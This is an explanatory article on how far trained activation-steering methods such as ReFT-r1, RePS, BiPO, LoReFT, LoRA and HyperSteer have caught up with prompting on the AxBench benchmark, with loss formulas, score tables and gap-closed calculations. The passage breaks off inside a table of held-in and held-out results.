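# How much of prompting's advantage trained steering methods have closed on AxBench

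## The AxBench steering test and the gap it first measured

AxBench is a benchmark for methods that steer a language model, meaning they make it write about something it would not otherwise have brought up. The experimenter picks a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and applies the method. A second language model then grades the answers on whether they mention the concept, address the question and read well. Before 2025, researchers had proposed many such methods but had no common test for them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have two and nine billion parameters. A written prompt scored highest, ahead of every technique that works on the model's internals, and finetuning came second.

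This mattered because many researchers hoped that the internal techniques would improve on prompting. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual complaints about the alternatives: prompts are brittle and take a lot of trial and error, while finetuning costs more and leaves changes that are hard to audit. An edit to the activations is small, and switching it off restores the original model, but these advantages matter little if the edit steers badly.

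Several groups have since reported that they have caught up with prompting. On the leaderboard in Stanford NLP's *AxBench* code repository, HyperSteer now scores slightly higher than prompting in both columns that list a result for it. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) claims a new best result, also above prompting, on two of the benchmark's four subsets. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the original comparison understated the performance of sparse autoencoders, which were among the worst performers. All of them measure progress from the 2025 scores, so their conclusions depend a good deal on how Wu, Arora and colleagues arrived at those scores.

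### Ways to get a bridge into an answer

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) word the example concept as "descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge". The example dates from 2024, when researchers at Anthropic found a pattern inside their model Claude that corresponded to the bridge and strengthened it. The chatbot then brought up the bridge in nearly every response. If a user asks how to reverse a list in Python, a steered model should explain the code and also mention the bridge, perhaps by using a list of the bridge's parts as the example.

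In AxBench's prompting method, a language model receives a description of the concept and writes a steering prompt, in effect an instruction to work the concept into every answer. The experimenter places this prompt before the user's instruction and leaves the steered model itself unchanged. The method needs only the description, not training examples, though the language model's prompt may not be the best one available.

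Finetuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that the model's original training fixed. The experimenter takes example answers that mention the bridge and adjusts the weights until such answers become more probable. Adjusting every weight is expensive, so most people use a cheap substitute, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. A weight matrix W inside the model turns an input vector x into xW. LoRA freezes W, learns two thin matrices A and B, and adds their product:

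x → xW + α · xAB

The number α sets the strength and is 1 by default. If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it holds four million numbers. With A and B at rank 4, meaning the narrow side of each is four numbers wide, LoRA learns 16,000. After training, the user can merge AB into W, and the model runs as fast as before.

Activation steering leaves the weights as they are and edits the intermediate results while the model runs. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Between one layer and the next, every token has a vector of numbers, its activation, which is roughly 2,000 numbers long in a model with two billion parameters. The activation holds whatever the layers so far have computed about that token in its context. The simplest form of steering adds a fixed vector to it at one layer:

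h ← h + α · w

Here h is the activation, w is the steering vector and α is the steering factor. The usual setup applies this addition at every token, both in the user's instruction and in the answer as the model generates it. If some direction in this 2,000-dimensional space corresponds to the bridge, moving every activation along it should make words about the bridge more probable.

One competitor sits awkwardly between a steering vector and LoRA. Low-rank representation finetuning, or LoReFT, edits activations too, but the size and direction of its edit depend on the activation it finds:

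h ← h + α · (hM + b − hR)Rᵀ

The columns of R are a few orthogonal directions. When α is 1, the edit replaces h's components along those directions with hM + b, a learned function of h. LoReFT applies this edit only at prompt tokens, not at answer tokens. In AxBench it acts at four layers, as LoRA does, while a steering vector acts at one. Wu, Arora and colleagues class it as a finetuning method, and it is not on the repository's leaderboard, which is for methods that use a single direction. How LoReFT is classified affects the gap, because it scored higher than any steering vector in the original results.

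### Five hundred concepts and 144 examples each

Wu, Arora and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labelled data, to break activations up into tens of thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. A language model then writes a short label for each feature, such as "terms related to apple trees", based on passages where the feature is active. Google had released sparse autoencoders for the Gemma-2 models, and the website Neuronpedia publishes the labels for their features.

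AxBench's main dataset, Concept500, has four subsets of 500 concepts each. Two cover layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and two cover layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each layer has its own autoencoder and therefore its own list of concepts, so the four subsets do not test the same 500 concepts.

OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini wrote the training data for each concept, at a cost of less than one cent per concept according to Stanford NLP. Each concept has 72 positive examples, which pair an instruction with a response that contains the concept, and 72 negative examples, whose responses do not contain it. Many concepts share the same negatives, and these answer different instructions from the positives. A method that only compares the two sets will therefore pick up the concept along with any other differences between them.

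### Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1

Difference-in-means is exactly such a comparison. It averages the activations of the tokens in the positive examples, does the same for the negative examples, and subtracts:

w = (1/|H⁺|) Σ h⁺ − (1/|H⁻|) Σ h⁻

H⁺ is the set of activations from the positive examples at the chosen layer, H⁻ is the set from the negative ones, and each sum runs over its own set. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for the bridge texts and (1, 1) for the others. The steering vector would be (2, 0), and steering would push every activation along the first axis. The method requires no training, only one pass over the 144 examples.

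ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation finetuning, is the method that Wu, Arora and colleagues proposed themselves. It also ends up with one vector w at one layer, but it gets there by training, and the same vector has to serve for two tasks. One task is detection. Each token i receives a score for how strongly the concept seems to be present there:

aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w)

The dot product measures how far the activation points along w, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The other task is steering. During training the method averages the k highest scores in the sequence and adds that multiple of w to every activation:

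hᵢ ← hᵢ + (mean of the k largest a) · w

Training then looks for the w that minimises the following loss:

− Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) + λ · Σ aᵢ (the second sum runs over tokens outside the top k)

The first part is the ordinary language-modelling loss with the edit switched on, which falls as the steered model assigns more probability to each next token yₜ of the training response, given the instruction x and the tokens so far. The second part is a penalty, with weight λ, on detection scores outside the top k. It pushes w toward a direction that responds strongly to a few tokens and hardly at all to the rest. For a five-token response with scores 0, 0.5, 4, 6 and 0.2, and with k = 2, the edit adds 5w to every activation and the penalty is 0.7λ. When the experimenter later uses w to steer new answers, the steering factor sets the strength.

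Both methods produce a direction, but they use different evidence to find it. Difference-in-means locates the region where texts about the bridge sit, without taking account of what the model writes, so pushing toward that region may not make the model produce such texts. ReFT-r1's loss is computed on the output itself. AxBench also has a detection test, in which a method must tell whether a passage contains the concept, and difference-in-means is among the best methods on it. The steering scores show that recognising a concept along a direction does not carry over very well to producing the concept by moving along it.

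### How the judge scores one answer

After the steered model has answered, the judge, again gpt-4o-mini, gives three scores, each of them 0, 1 or 2. The concept score is 0 if the bridge is missing, 1 if it appears minimally or awkwardly, and 2 if the answer works it in fully. The instruction score measures whether the answer deals with what the user asked, and the fluency score measures whether it reads as natural language. AxBench combines them by their harmonic mean, which is the steering score:

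steering score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Their ordinary average is 1.67, so the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lowest score. If any of the three scores is zero, the steering score is zero. Some invented answers to the Python question illustrate this.

| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Steering score |
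|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the code, with the bridge's parts as the example list | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Explains the code, then tacks on a stray remark about the bridge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Explains the code in clumsy English, with the same stray remark | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Explains the code and never mentions the bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeats the name of the bridge until it runs out of room | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

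The fourth row shows what an unsteered model would normally do. An unsteered answer therefore scores zero, however good it is, and so does one steered much too strongly.

Because each component takes only three values, a single answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The published figures are averages over many answers. If a method averages 0.6, at most 60% of its answers scored above zero, since each of those scored at least 1. The other 40% or more scored zero on at least one of the three components. An average of 0.6 therefore means that the method often fails completely, rather than that its answers are usually a bit weak. All of this depends on the ratings of a single small model.

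### How AxBench picks the steering factor

Using a steering vector requires choosing a factor that sets how strongly to apply it. If the factor is too small, the answer to the Python question never mentions the bridge, and if it is too large, the answer becomes incoherent text about suspension cables that no longer addresses the question. The right factor differs between vectors, so AxBench searches for it separately for each concept.

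For each concept, the experimenter draws 10 instructions at random from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of requests for testing chat models. The steered model answers each instruction at 14 different steering factors, giving 140 answers per concept. For the Gemma-2 models, Wu, Yu and colleagues limited each answer to 128 tokens and used a sampling temperature of 1.0, which means the model draws each token at random from its own unmodified probabilities. The experimenter uses five of the instructions to choose the factor with the highest average steering score from the judge. The result in the table comes only from the answers to the other five instructions at that factor.

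The highest of the 14 averages is probably high partly by luck, so reporting it would tend to overstate how well the method works. The split avoids this by scoring on fresh instructions. The concepts still come from the method's training data, which makes this a test on held-in concepts. The original test does not cover held-out concepts, which are absent from a method's training data.

The split does not make the choice of factor reliable, though, because each factor's average is based on only five answers. If one of the five goes from 0 to 2, perhaps because of an unlucky word early on, the average moves by 0.4. Over 500 concepts and 2,500 scored answers, such accidents mostly cancel in the reported mean, but choosing a poor factor for some of the concepts still lowers the method's score. Bao and colleagues call the procedure brittle for this sort of reason, and they add that it takes a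 lot of computation, because every new vector needs its own round of sampling.

Prompting won even though the comparison also somewhat favours steering. A steering vector gets 14 attempts per concept, and the judge's own ratings are used to choose among them, while a written prompt has no comparable setting to adjust.

### The scores of 2025

These are the original steering scores for the prompt and four of the methods, each measured on 500 concepts per column.

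| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

LoRA scored 0.602 on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, a little under ReFT-r1 and well under LoReFT. ReFT-r1's result is respectable, since it learns one vector at one layer while LoRA had four layers. Several older ways of finding a direction did worse than even the sparse autoencoder. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate the positive activations from the negative ones. It scored 0.108 on the same model and layer when Wu, Arora and colleagues used its weights as a steering vector.

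In the Gemma-2-9B layer 20 results, which later papers cite most readily, the prompt scores 0.298 above LoReFT, 0.445 above ReFT-r1 and 0.753 above difference-in-means. By the earlier reasoning about the scale, at least 54% of the prompt's answers must have scored above zero. At most 63% did for ReFT-r1, and at most about 32% for difference-in-means. So even after a search over 14 steering strengths, at least two thirds of the difference-in-means answers missed the concept, missed the question or were incoherent English.

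On the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, the prompt and LoReFT were practically tied. At layer 10, LoReFT scored 0.701 and the prompt 0.698, with ReFT-r1 only 0.065 behind the prompt. At layer 20, the prompt and LoReFT were within 0.01 of each other. The claim that prompting outperforms all existing methods holds for the averages over the four combinations of model and layer (0.894 for the prompt, 0.741 for LoReFT), but almost all of that difference comes from the 9B model.

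The table suggests that prompting pulls ahead as models grow, even though each column uses its own list of concepts. A prompt does not act at any layer, so its score can differ between two columns for the same model only because of the concepts or chance. The scores are close, at 0.698 and 0.731 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.075 and 1.072 on Gemma-2-9B, so the lists seem to be about equally hard for prompting. The rise of about 0.35 from the smaller model to the larger one is therefore probably due to Gemma-2-9B following written instructions better. LoReFT gained only about 0.06 from the same change of model. However, two models from one family are weak evidence of a trend.

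The same comparison shows that ReFT-r1 performs worse at later layers. Its score falls from 0.633 to 0.509 between layers 10 and 20 of the small model, and from 0.630 to 0.401 between layers 20 and 31 of the large one. Difference-in-means also drops at the later layers. Prompting and LoReFT scores barely change, so harder concepts are unlikely to explain the drops. The later layer is a worse place to add a single vector, at least one trained this way. Part of the gap between prompting and steering at layer 31 is therefore due to the choice of layer.

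### Gap closed

Papers that try to catch up with the prompt report their results as raw steering scores, and these are awkward to compare when each column has a different floor and a different ceiling. One way to put them on a common footing is to ask how much of the original distance a new method covers:

gap closed = (method's score − ReFT-r1's score) / (prompt's score − ReFT-r1's score)

All three scores must come from the same model and the same concepts. A method that matches ReFT-r1 has closed 0% of the gap, and one that matches the prompt has closed 100%. The figure is above 100% for a method that beats the prompt, as HyperSteer does with a score of 1.091 on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, and negative for one that does worse than ReFT-r1. ReFT-r1 is the starting point because it was the best activation steering method in the original comparison, excluding LoReFT for the reasons above.

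LoReFT makes a convenient worked example, since it was in the table from the beginning.

| Subset | Prompt's lead over ReFT-r1 | LoReFT's gain over ReFT-r1 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.065 | 0.068 | 105% |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.222 | 0.213 | 96% |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.445 | 0.147 | 33% |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.671 | 0.363 | 54% |

The last two rows show one way the share of the gap closed can mislead. The share rises from 33% on the layer 20 subset to 54% on the layer 31 subset, even though LoReFT's score fell slightly, from 0.777 to 0.764, and the prompt scored practically the same on both. It rises because ReFT-r1, the starting method, did much worse at layer 31. Changing the starting method has a similar effect. With the same LoReFT answers at layer 20, the share would be 60% if difference-in-means replaced ReFT-r1.

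In the top row, Gemma-2-2B at layer 10, the prompt's lead is so small that dividing by it magnifies small differences. LoReFT's gain of 0.068 there equals 105% of the lead, while a gain more than twice as large on the 9B model equals only a third of the lead on that model. A change of 0.01 in a method's score, which could easily be noise, moves the result by 15 percentage points at layer 10 of the small model and by about 2 points at layer 20 of the large one. A percentage for the small model at layer 10 therefore means very little without the raw scores.

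Averaging across columns needs care for the same reason. The mean of LoReFT's four percentages is 72%. Averaging the steering scores before taking the ratio gives 56%, because the small gap at layer 10 then counts for less than the large one at layer 31. Both calculations are valid, so a paper could make a method look much closer to the prompt by averaging the percentages. Better prompts would raise the prompting score and widen the gap for every method.

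## RePS, a preference-based objective tested from 2B to 27B parameters

In the original comparison, ReFT-r1, LoReFT and LoRA were all trained to steer by imitation, using the language-modelling loss on answers that contain the concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspected that this training signal was limiting the methods' performance. Their new loss, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), instead compares two answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, a steering vector trained with RePS scored 0.892, closing about 59% of the gap between ReFT-r1 (0.630) and prompting (1.075). However, a vector trained by imitation in their new set-up already achieved more than half of that gain.

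### What imitation leaves out

One training example pairs the concept "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects" with the question of what a fixed asset is in finance. The steered answer compares the asset to a protein and its work to that of an enzyme. An ordinary answer covers property, machinery and depreciation.

Training by imitation raises the probability of every token in the steered answer. Many of those tokens would appear in any decent answer to the question, so the loss can fall even if the vector has little to do with biochemistry. The loss doesn't include the ordinary answer, which the model writes by default and the steered answer has to replace. Comparing the two answers to the same instruction partly cancels out the finance content they share and leaves the biochemistry.

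Wu, Yu and colleagues give a more general reason why RePS beats imitation. Developers finish training a chat model by showing it which of two answers people prefer, and imitation does not use that kind of signal. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and they leave the question to future work.

The original AxBench data had no such pairs, so Wu, Yu and colleagues created 72 per concept by adding an ordinary answer to each instruction that already had a steered one.

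### The RePS loss

Call the instruction x, the steered answer s and the ordinary answer o, with |s| and |o| for their lengths in tokens. RePS runs the model in two conditions. In the first, it adds α · w to the activations as usual. In the second, it removes whatever part of the activation h points along w:

h ← h − (ReLU(h · w) / ‖w‖²) · w

If the activation is (3, 1) and w is (2, 0), the dot product is 6 and ‖w‖² is 4, so the edit subtracts 1.5 times w and leaves (0, 1). If the activation points away from w, the dot product is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero and the edit leaves the activation unchanged.

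Write p₊ for the model's probabilities with the vector added and p₋ for its probabilities with the direction removed. Each condition has a margin, and the loss combines the two:

M₊ = (β₊ / |s|) · log p₊(s | x) − (1 / |o|) · log p₊(o | x)

M₋ = (β₋ / |o|) · log p₋(o | x) − (1 / |s|) · log p₋(s | x)

loss = − log σ(M₊) − log σ(M₋)

The logistic function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so the loss is small when both margins are large. M₊ grows as adding the vector makes the steered answer more probable and the ordinary answer less probable. M₋ grows as removing the direction makes the ordinary answer more probable and the steered answer less probable. Training therefore favors a direction that introduces the concept when added and suppresses it when removed.

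Dividing by length is necessary because the log-probability of an answer is a sum of negative terms, one per token. A 100-token answer averaging −0.8 per token totals −80, while a 50-token answer averaging −1 totals −50. The shorter answer has the higher total even though its tokens are less probable on average. Dividing by length gives the longer answer the higher score.

The scaling terms β₊ and β₋ come from the unsteered model's probabilities p:

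β₊ = max(log p(o | x) − log p(s | x), 1)

β₋ = max(log p(s | x) − log p(o | x), 1)

An unsteered model would hardly ever explain fixed assets through enzymes, so log p(s | x) is much lower than log p(o | x). That makes β₊ large, which gives more weight to steered answers that were less likely to begin with. β₋ is usually at its minimum of 1.

This weight can be very large. If both answers are 100 tokens long and the unsteered model gives the steered answer a log-probability of −300 and the ordinary one −100, β₊ is 200. Raising the steered answer's average log-probability by 0.1 per token then increases M₊ by 20, while lowering the ordinary answer's average by 0.1 increases M₊ by only 0.1. If the log-probabilities in β₊ are totals over the answer, as in the formula, the first half of the loss is close to imitation with a heavy weight on the most unlikely answers, which would make RePS closer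 to imitation than its name suggests.

For the same concept, RePS and imitation produce vectors that have high cosine similarity and favour similar output tokens. But the vectors fail differently when the steering factor is too high. At a factor of 40, with a concept about enjoyable experiences and a question about which herbs to dry, the RePS vector gave rambling phrases about joyful gatherings, and the imitation vector gave mostly commas and stray words. The judge's fluency scores hardly reflect this difference. Imitation vectors are better at detecting a concept in a text.

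RePS can also train LoRA and LoReFT. These methods have no single direction to remove, so the second condition applies them with a negative factor.

### BiPO, the earlier preference loss

RePS revises bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO). In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed BiPO for personas and truthfulness after noticing that vectors taken from differences in activations often failed to change the text the model generated. Like RePS, BiPO trains on pairs of answers, but in the second condition it subtracts the vector, whereas RePS removes a direction. BiPO also differs in measuring both answers against the unsteered model.

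That last feature matters for unusual concepts. In the example above, suppose the vector raises the steered answer from −300 to −250 and leaves the ordinary one at −100. BiPO counts only the improvement of 50 and multiplies it by 0.1, which gives a margin of 5. The loss is then almost zero, so further training barely changes the vector, even though the steered answer is still far less probable than the ordinary one. Wu, Yu and colleagues dropped the reference because they expected it to keep the steered model too close to the original.

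BiPO vectors scored only 0.217 on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, less than difference-in-means. The comparison is not entirely fair, because BiPO was trained at a fixed steering factor of 1 and RePS at a range of larger ones. A fixed factor also greatly hurts imitation, so some of BiPO's poor result may come from the factor rather than its loss. BiPO has done better on other tasks. Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Steering Gemini Using BiPO Vectors*, used a version of it to raise Gemini 1.5's scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark by more than 10%. When they moved to an updated Gemini, prompting improved so much that the vectors no longer beat it, and they ended the project.

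### Sampling the steering factor during training

Older methods trained a vector at a factor of 1 and searched for a better factor afterwards. Wu, Yu and colleagues instead draw a random factor at each training step, choosing from the even numbers from 2 to 20 for the Gemma-2 models. They do this with both the imitation loss and RePS.

The reason is that an edit has to be roughly the same size as the activation it changes to have much effect on later layers, and activations grow as they pass through the model. With a factor of 1, the vector itself has to grow to that size during training. With a factor of 10, a small change in w changes the edit α · w ten times as much, so the edit reaches that size sooner. The learned vectors had lengths of about 20 to 30, and the factors were chosen to make up the rest.

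In the ablation, scores vary much more across tuning runs without sampled factors than across runs with them, so sampling makes a single unlucky setting less likely to ruin a vector. The ablation does not show how much sampling adds to the final score, because the tuning runs used three concepts and the 500-concept results do not include RePS or imitation without sampling.

The closest result to such a row comes from the original benchmark, where a vector trained by imitation at a fixed factor of 1 scored 0.024 on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. Bao and colleagues compare this with the 0.788 that imitation reached with sampled factors, although the two vectors also came from different tuning procedures. Sampling does not remove the need to search for a factor after training. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), which uses RePS as a baseline on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, still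 picks a factor for each concept on validation data.

### The scores by model size

Wu, Yu and colleagues combined three losses with three kinds of edit. They also added two newer, larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, but did not run BiPO on them. In this table, "imitation" means the language-modelling loss with sampled factors, and "vector" means a single steering vector at one layer.

| Edit and loss | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
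|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Vector, imitation | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, BiPO | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.188 | – | – |
| LoRA, imitation | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
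| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, BiPO | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.084 | – | – |
| LoReFT, imitation | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

The steering vector scores higher in all six columns when trained with RePS than when trained by imitation. But at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, the original LoReFT had already scored 0.764, slightly above the best RePS result of 0.759. This is the one exception to the abstract's claim that RePS outperforms every existing method trained by imitation.

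### How much of the gain comes from preferences

For the four Gemma-2 columns, ReFT-r1's scores make it possible to split the progress of the steering vector into two steps.

| Subset | Gap closed by imitation with sampled factors | Gap closed by RePS |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 46% | 189% |
| 2B, layer 20 | 27% | 44% |
| 9B, layer 20 | 36% | 59% |
| 9B, layer 31 | 27% | 33% |

The percentage in the top row is as high as 189% because the prompt's lead there is so small; the score rose by only 0.123. On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, imitation adds 0.158 to ReFT-r1's score, and switching to RePS adds another 0.104. At layer 31 RePS adds very little. If the four scores are averaged before taking the ratio, imitation closes 30% of the gap and RePS 50%.

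Sampled factors explain only part of the first step. Unlike the new vectors, ReFT-r1 has to find a direction that also detects the concept. The new vectors were also tuned with a grid search of 72 training runs for each combination of edit and loss. LoReFT offers a rough check, because its original version used imitation too. With sampled factors and new tuning, its score rose from 0.701 to 0.768 and from 0.722 to 0.790 on the small model, but fell from 0.777 to 0.722 and from 0.764 to 0.725 on the 9B model. The new set-up therefore does not always improve scores, and it seems to suit single vectors best.

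The second step is a fairer test of the loss, since both vectors had sampled factors and the same tuning budget. The gain of 0.104 over 500 concepts is too large to attribute to chance. When Bao and colleagues reran the RePS vector on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, it averaged 0.877 over ten random splits of the test instructions. Individual splits ranged from 0.831 to 0.906, which corresponds to closing between 45% and 62% of the gap. The published 0.892 falls within that range, and all ten splits scored above imitation's 0.788.

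Wu, Yu and colleagues also let the steering factor vary from token to token, switched the vector off partway through the answer, and had a language model write extra training examples for the cases where steering failed, but none of this added much. Small adjustments to the steering strength probably won't close the remaining gap of 0.183 between the RePS vector and the prompt on Gemma-2-9B.

### From 9B to 27B

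The original AxBench paper did not test ReFT-r1 on Gemma-3, so the gap closed can't be calculated for the two larger models. The ratio of the RePS vector's score to the prompt's is the next best measure.

| Model | RePS vector | Prompt | Ratio | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.892 | 1.075 | 0.83 | 0.183 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.230 | 1.486 | 0.83 | 0.256 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.269 | 1.547 | 0.82 | 0.278 |

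The vector's score rises with model size at about the same rate as the prompt's, so it stays at roughly five sixths of the prompt's score while the gap in points grows by half. This is more encouraging for steering vectors than the original results, in which ReFT-r1 fell from 91% of the prompt's score on Gemma-2-2B at layer 10 to 59% on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. However, the steady ratio depends on choosing a good layer. The ratio is only 0.58 at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, and for the Gemma-3 models the experimenters searched seven layers for the best one.

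The Gemma-3 runs also differ from the others in ways that make the absolute scores hard to compare. They use 100 concepts, taken from the list for Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, rather than 500. They also allow answers of up to 768 tokens instead of 128. For nearly every Gemma model tested with prompting, the steering score rose with the permitted length, and 768 was chosen because prompting did best there on average. This avoids handicapping the prompt but inflates every score in the last two columns. Part of the jump from 1.075 to 1.486 must come from the longer limit. On Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model from another family, Bao and colleagues kept the 128-token limit, and the prompt scored only 1.060, against 0.947 for a RePS vector.

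Wu, Yu and colleagues found that steering scores rose when they trained without the marker that ends an answer, and they suspected that the judge gives longer answers higher scores.

The training data changed too. AxBench had matched training instructions to the type of concept, so a mathematics concept came with maths problems, while all test instructions came from Alpaca-Eval. Trained methods were therefore tested on a different kind of instruction from the kind they had learned on, a problem that prompting does not have. For Gemma-3, all training instructions came from the general text pool. This should help the vectors, so the ratio of 0.83 might have been lower on the old data.

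The choice of loss no longer matters much on these larger models. RePS leads imitation by 0.011 on the 12B model and 0.041 on the 27B model. In the rerun by Bao and colleagues, scores varied between concepts with a standard deviation of about 0.36. With 100 concepts, a similar spread would leave an uncertainty of roughly 0.04 in each average. Testing both losses on the same concepts cancels some of this uncertainty, but a lead of 0.011 is still no evidence of a difference. Wu, Yu and colleagues think their longer tuning search on Gemma-3 raised the scores of all methods and so narrowed the margin.

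### LoRA and LoReFT pass the prompt on the small model only

RePS-trained methods beat the prompt most clearly on Gemma-2-2B. At layer 20, LoReFT trained with RePS scored 0.805 and LoRA scored 0.793, compared with 0.731 for the prompt. At layer 10, both beat the prompt's 0.698, as did the RePS vector with 0.756. LoReFT trained by imitation also beat the prompt on both subsets, so preference training was not essential to beating it. The prompt's low scores on this model also make it easier to beat.

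On Gemma-2-9B, RePS-trained LoReFT drops to 0.757 and LoRA to 0.631 at layer 20, or 70% and 59% of the prompt's score. LoRA stays at around 64% of the prompt's score on the Gemma-3 models. LoReFT falls to 0.651 on the 12B model and 0.436 on the 27B model, where the prompt scores 1.547 and LoReFT reaches only 28% of that.

LoReFT's 27B score is weak evidence of how well it could do on that model, because Wu, Yu and colleagues did not tune it there. They judged that reasonable performance would take an impractical number of runs. They did tune it on the 12B model, where it still scored less than half as much as the prompt, whichever loss they used.

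Surprisingly, more flexible edits lose to a single vector. Bao and colleagues suggest that they overfit. In their trials on Gemma-2-2B, even a rank-1 version of ReFT could memorise the 72 training examples, and it then steered well on the training instructions but failed on new ones. A rank-4 edit at four layers has more capacity to memorise. However, overfitting on Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, does not explain why LoReFT did well on that model in the AxBench results.

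LoRA may also have been poorly tuned. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for a rank-8 LoRA on Gemma-2-2B over 500 concepts with the same judge, well above the 0.798 that RePS achieved at rank 4. For each concept, it used the learning rate that worked best on the other 499. The two experiments may differ in other respects, such as answer length, so better training may not explain the whole 0.116 difference. Even so, it is too early to conclude from the RePS results that LoRA steers worse than a vector at any model size.

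### Suppressing a concept

RePS also trains on removing a direction, so its vectors might suppress concepts well. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this by rewriting the test instructions to ask for the concept, then trying to suppress it with either a steering vector at a negative factor or a system prompt that forbids the concept. They scored the outputs as before, but replaced the concept score with 2 minus that score.

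Prompting scored highest here too, in all six columns. On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 it scored 1.447, against 1.154 for the imitation vector and 1.100 for the RePS vector. On Gemma-3-27B the figures were 1.258, 0.940 and 1.031. RePS vectors did better than imitation vectors on both Gemma-3 models but slightly worse on every Gemma-2 subset, which is surprising given that only RePS has suppression in its loss. Vectors held up better than prompts when users deliberately tried to override the system prompt. Zhengxuan Wu, the RePS paper's first author, based his case for RePS on vectors' resistance to such attempts in *On representation steering* (2025), a post on Stanford NLP's website, where he conceded that trained edits still lag behind prompting on AxBench.

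## HyperSteer and flow-based steering on concepts never seen in training

A prompt works for any concept that someone can describe in a sentence, whereas vectors from ReFT-r1 or RePS need separate examples and a separate training run for each concept. HyperSteer and flow-based activation steering (FLAS) instead each train one network on thousands of concepts, so that it can produce an edit for a new concept from the description alone.

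HyperSteer matches prompting on concepts from its training data but scores lower on new ones. FLAS (May 2026) reports higher scores than prompting on new concepts too, by a wide margin on Gemma-2-2B and by 0.022 on Gemma-2-9B. For both methods, the new concepts come from the same list of labels as the training concepts, so they may be more similar to the training concepts than "new" suggests.

### How HyperSteer produces a vector

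A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is used as part of another network. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained one that takes a concept description and outputs a steering vector. They built it from a copy of the model they wanted to steer, so it could already process English. For Gemma-2-2B, they kept 22 of the model's 26 layers and added new attention parts to each.

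In the best version, the model first processes the user's instruction without any edit, and HyperSteer keeps the activations at layer 20. The hypernetwork then processes the concept description, and at each of its layers the description's tokens draw on those saved activations. After the last layer, a small network turns the activation of the description's final token into a vector Δ. The model then answers the instruction with Δ, times a steering factor, added to every activation at layer 20:

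h ← h + α · Δ(description, instruction)

The description's tokens draw on the saved activations through cross-attention, in which each token takes a weighted average of information from the tokens of a different text, rather than its own text as in ordinary attention. For example, cross-attention compares each token of "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" with every token of a question about reversing a Python list, and gives more weight to the activations of tokens that match better. The vector can therefore depend on the question being about code. Sun and colleagues found that nearly all the description's tokens put most of their weight on the same few tokens of the instruction.

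HyperSteer trains its hypernetwork to imitate AxBench's 72 positive examples per concept, keeping the steered model's weights frozen. ReFT-r1 learns a separate vector from scratch for each concept, while the hypernetwork uses one set of weights for about 16,000 concepts. It can therefore learn how descriptions in general relate to useful vectors, which should carry over to new descriptions.

### Scores on held-in and held-out concepts

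Sun and colleagues tested HyperSteer on AxBench's usual 500 concepts (held-in) and on 500 concepts kept out of training (held-out). All edits act at layer 20.

| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
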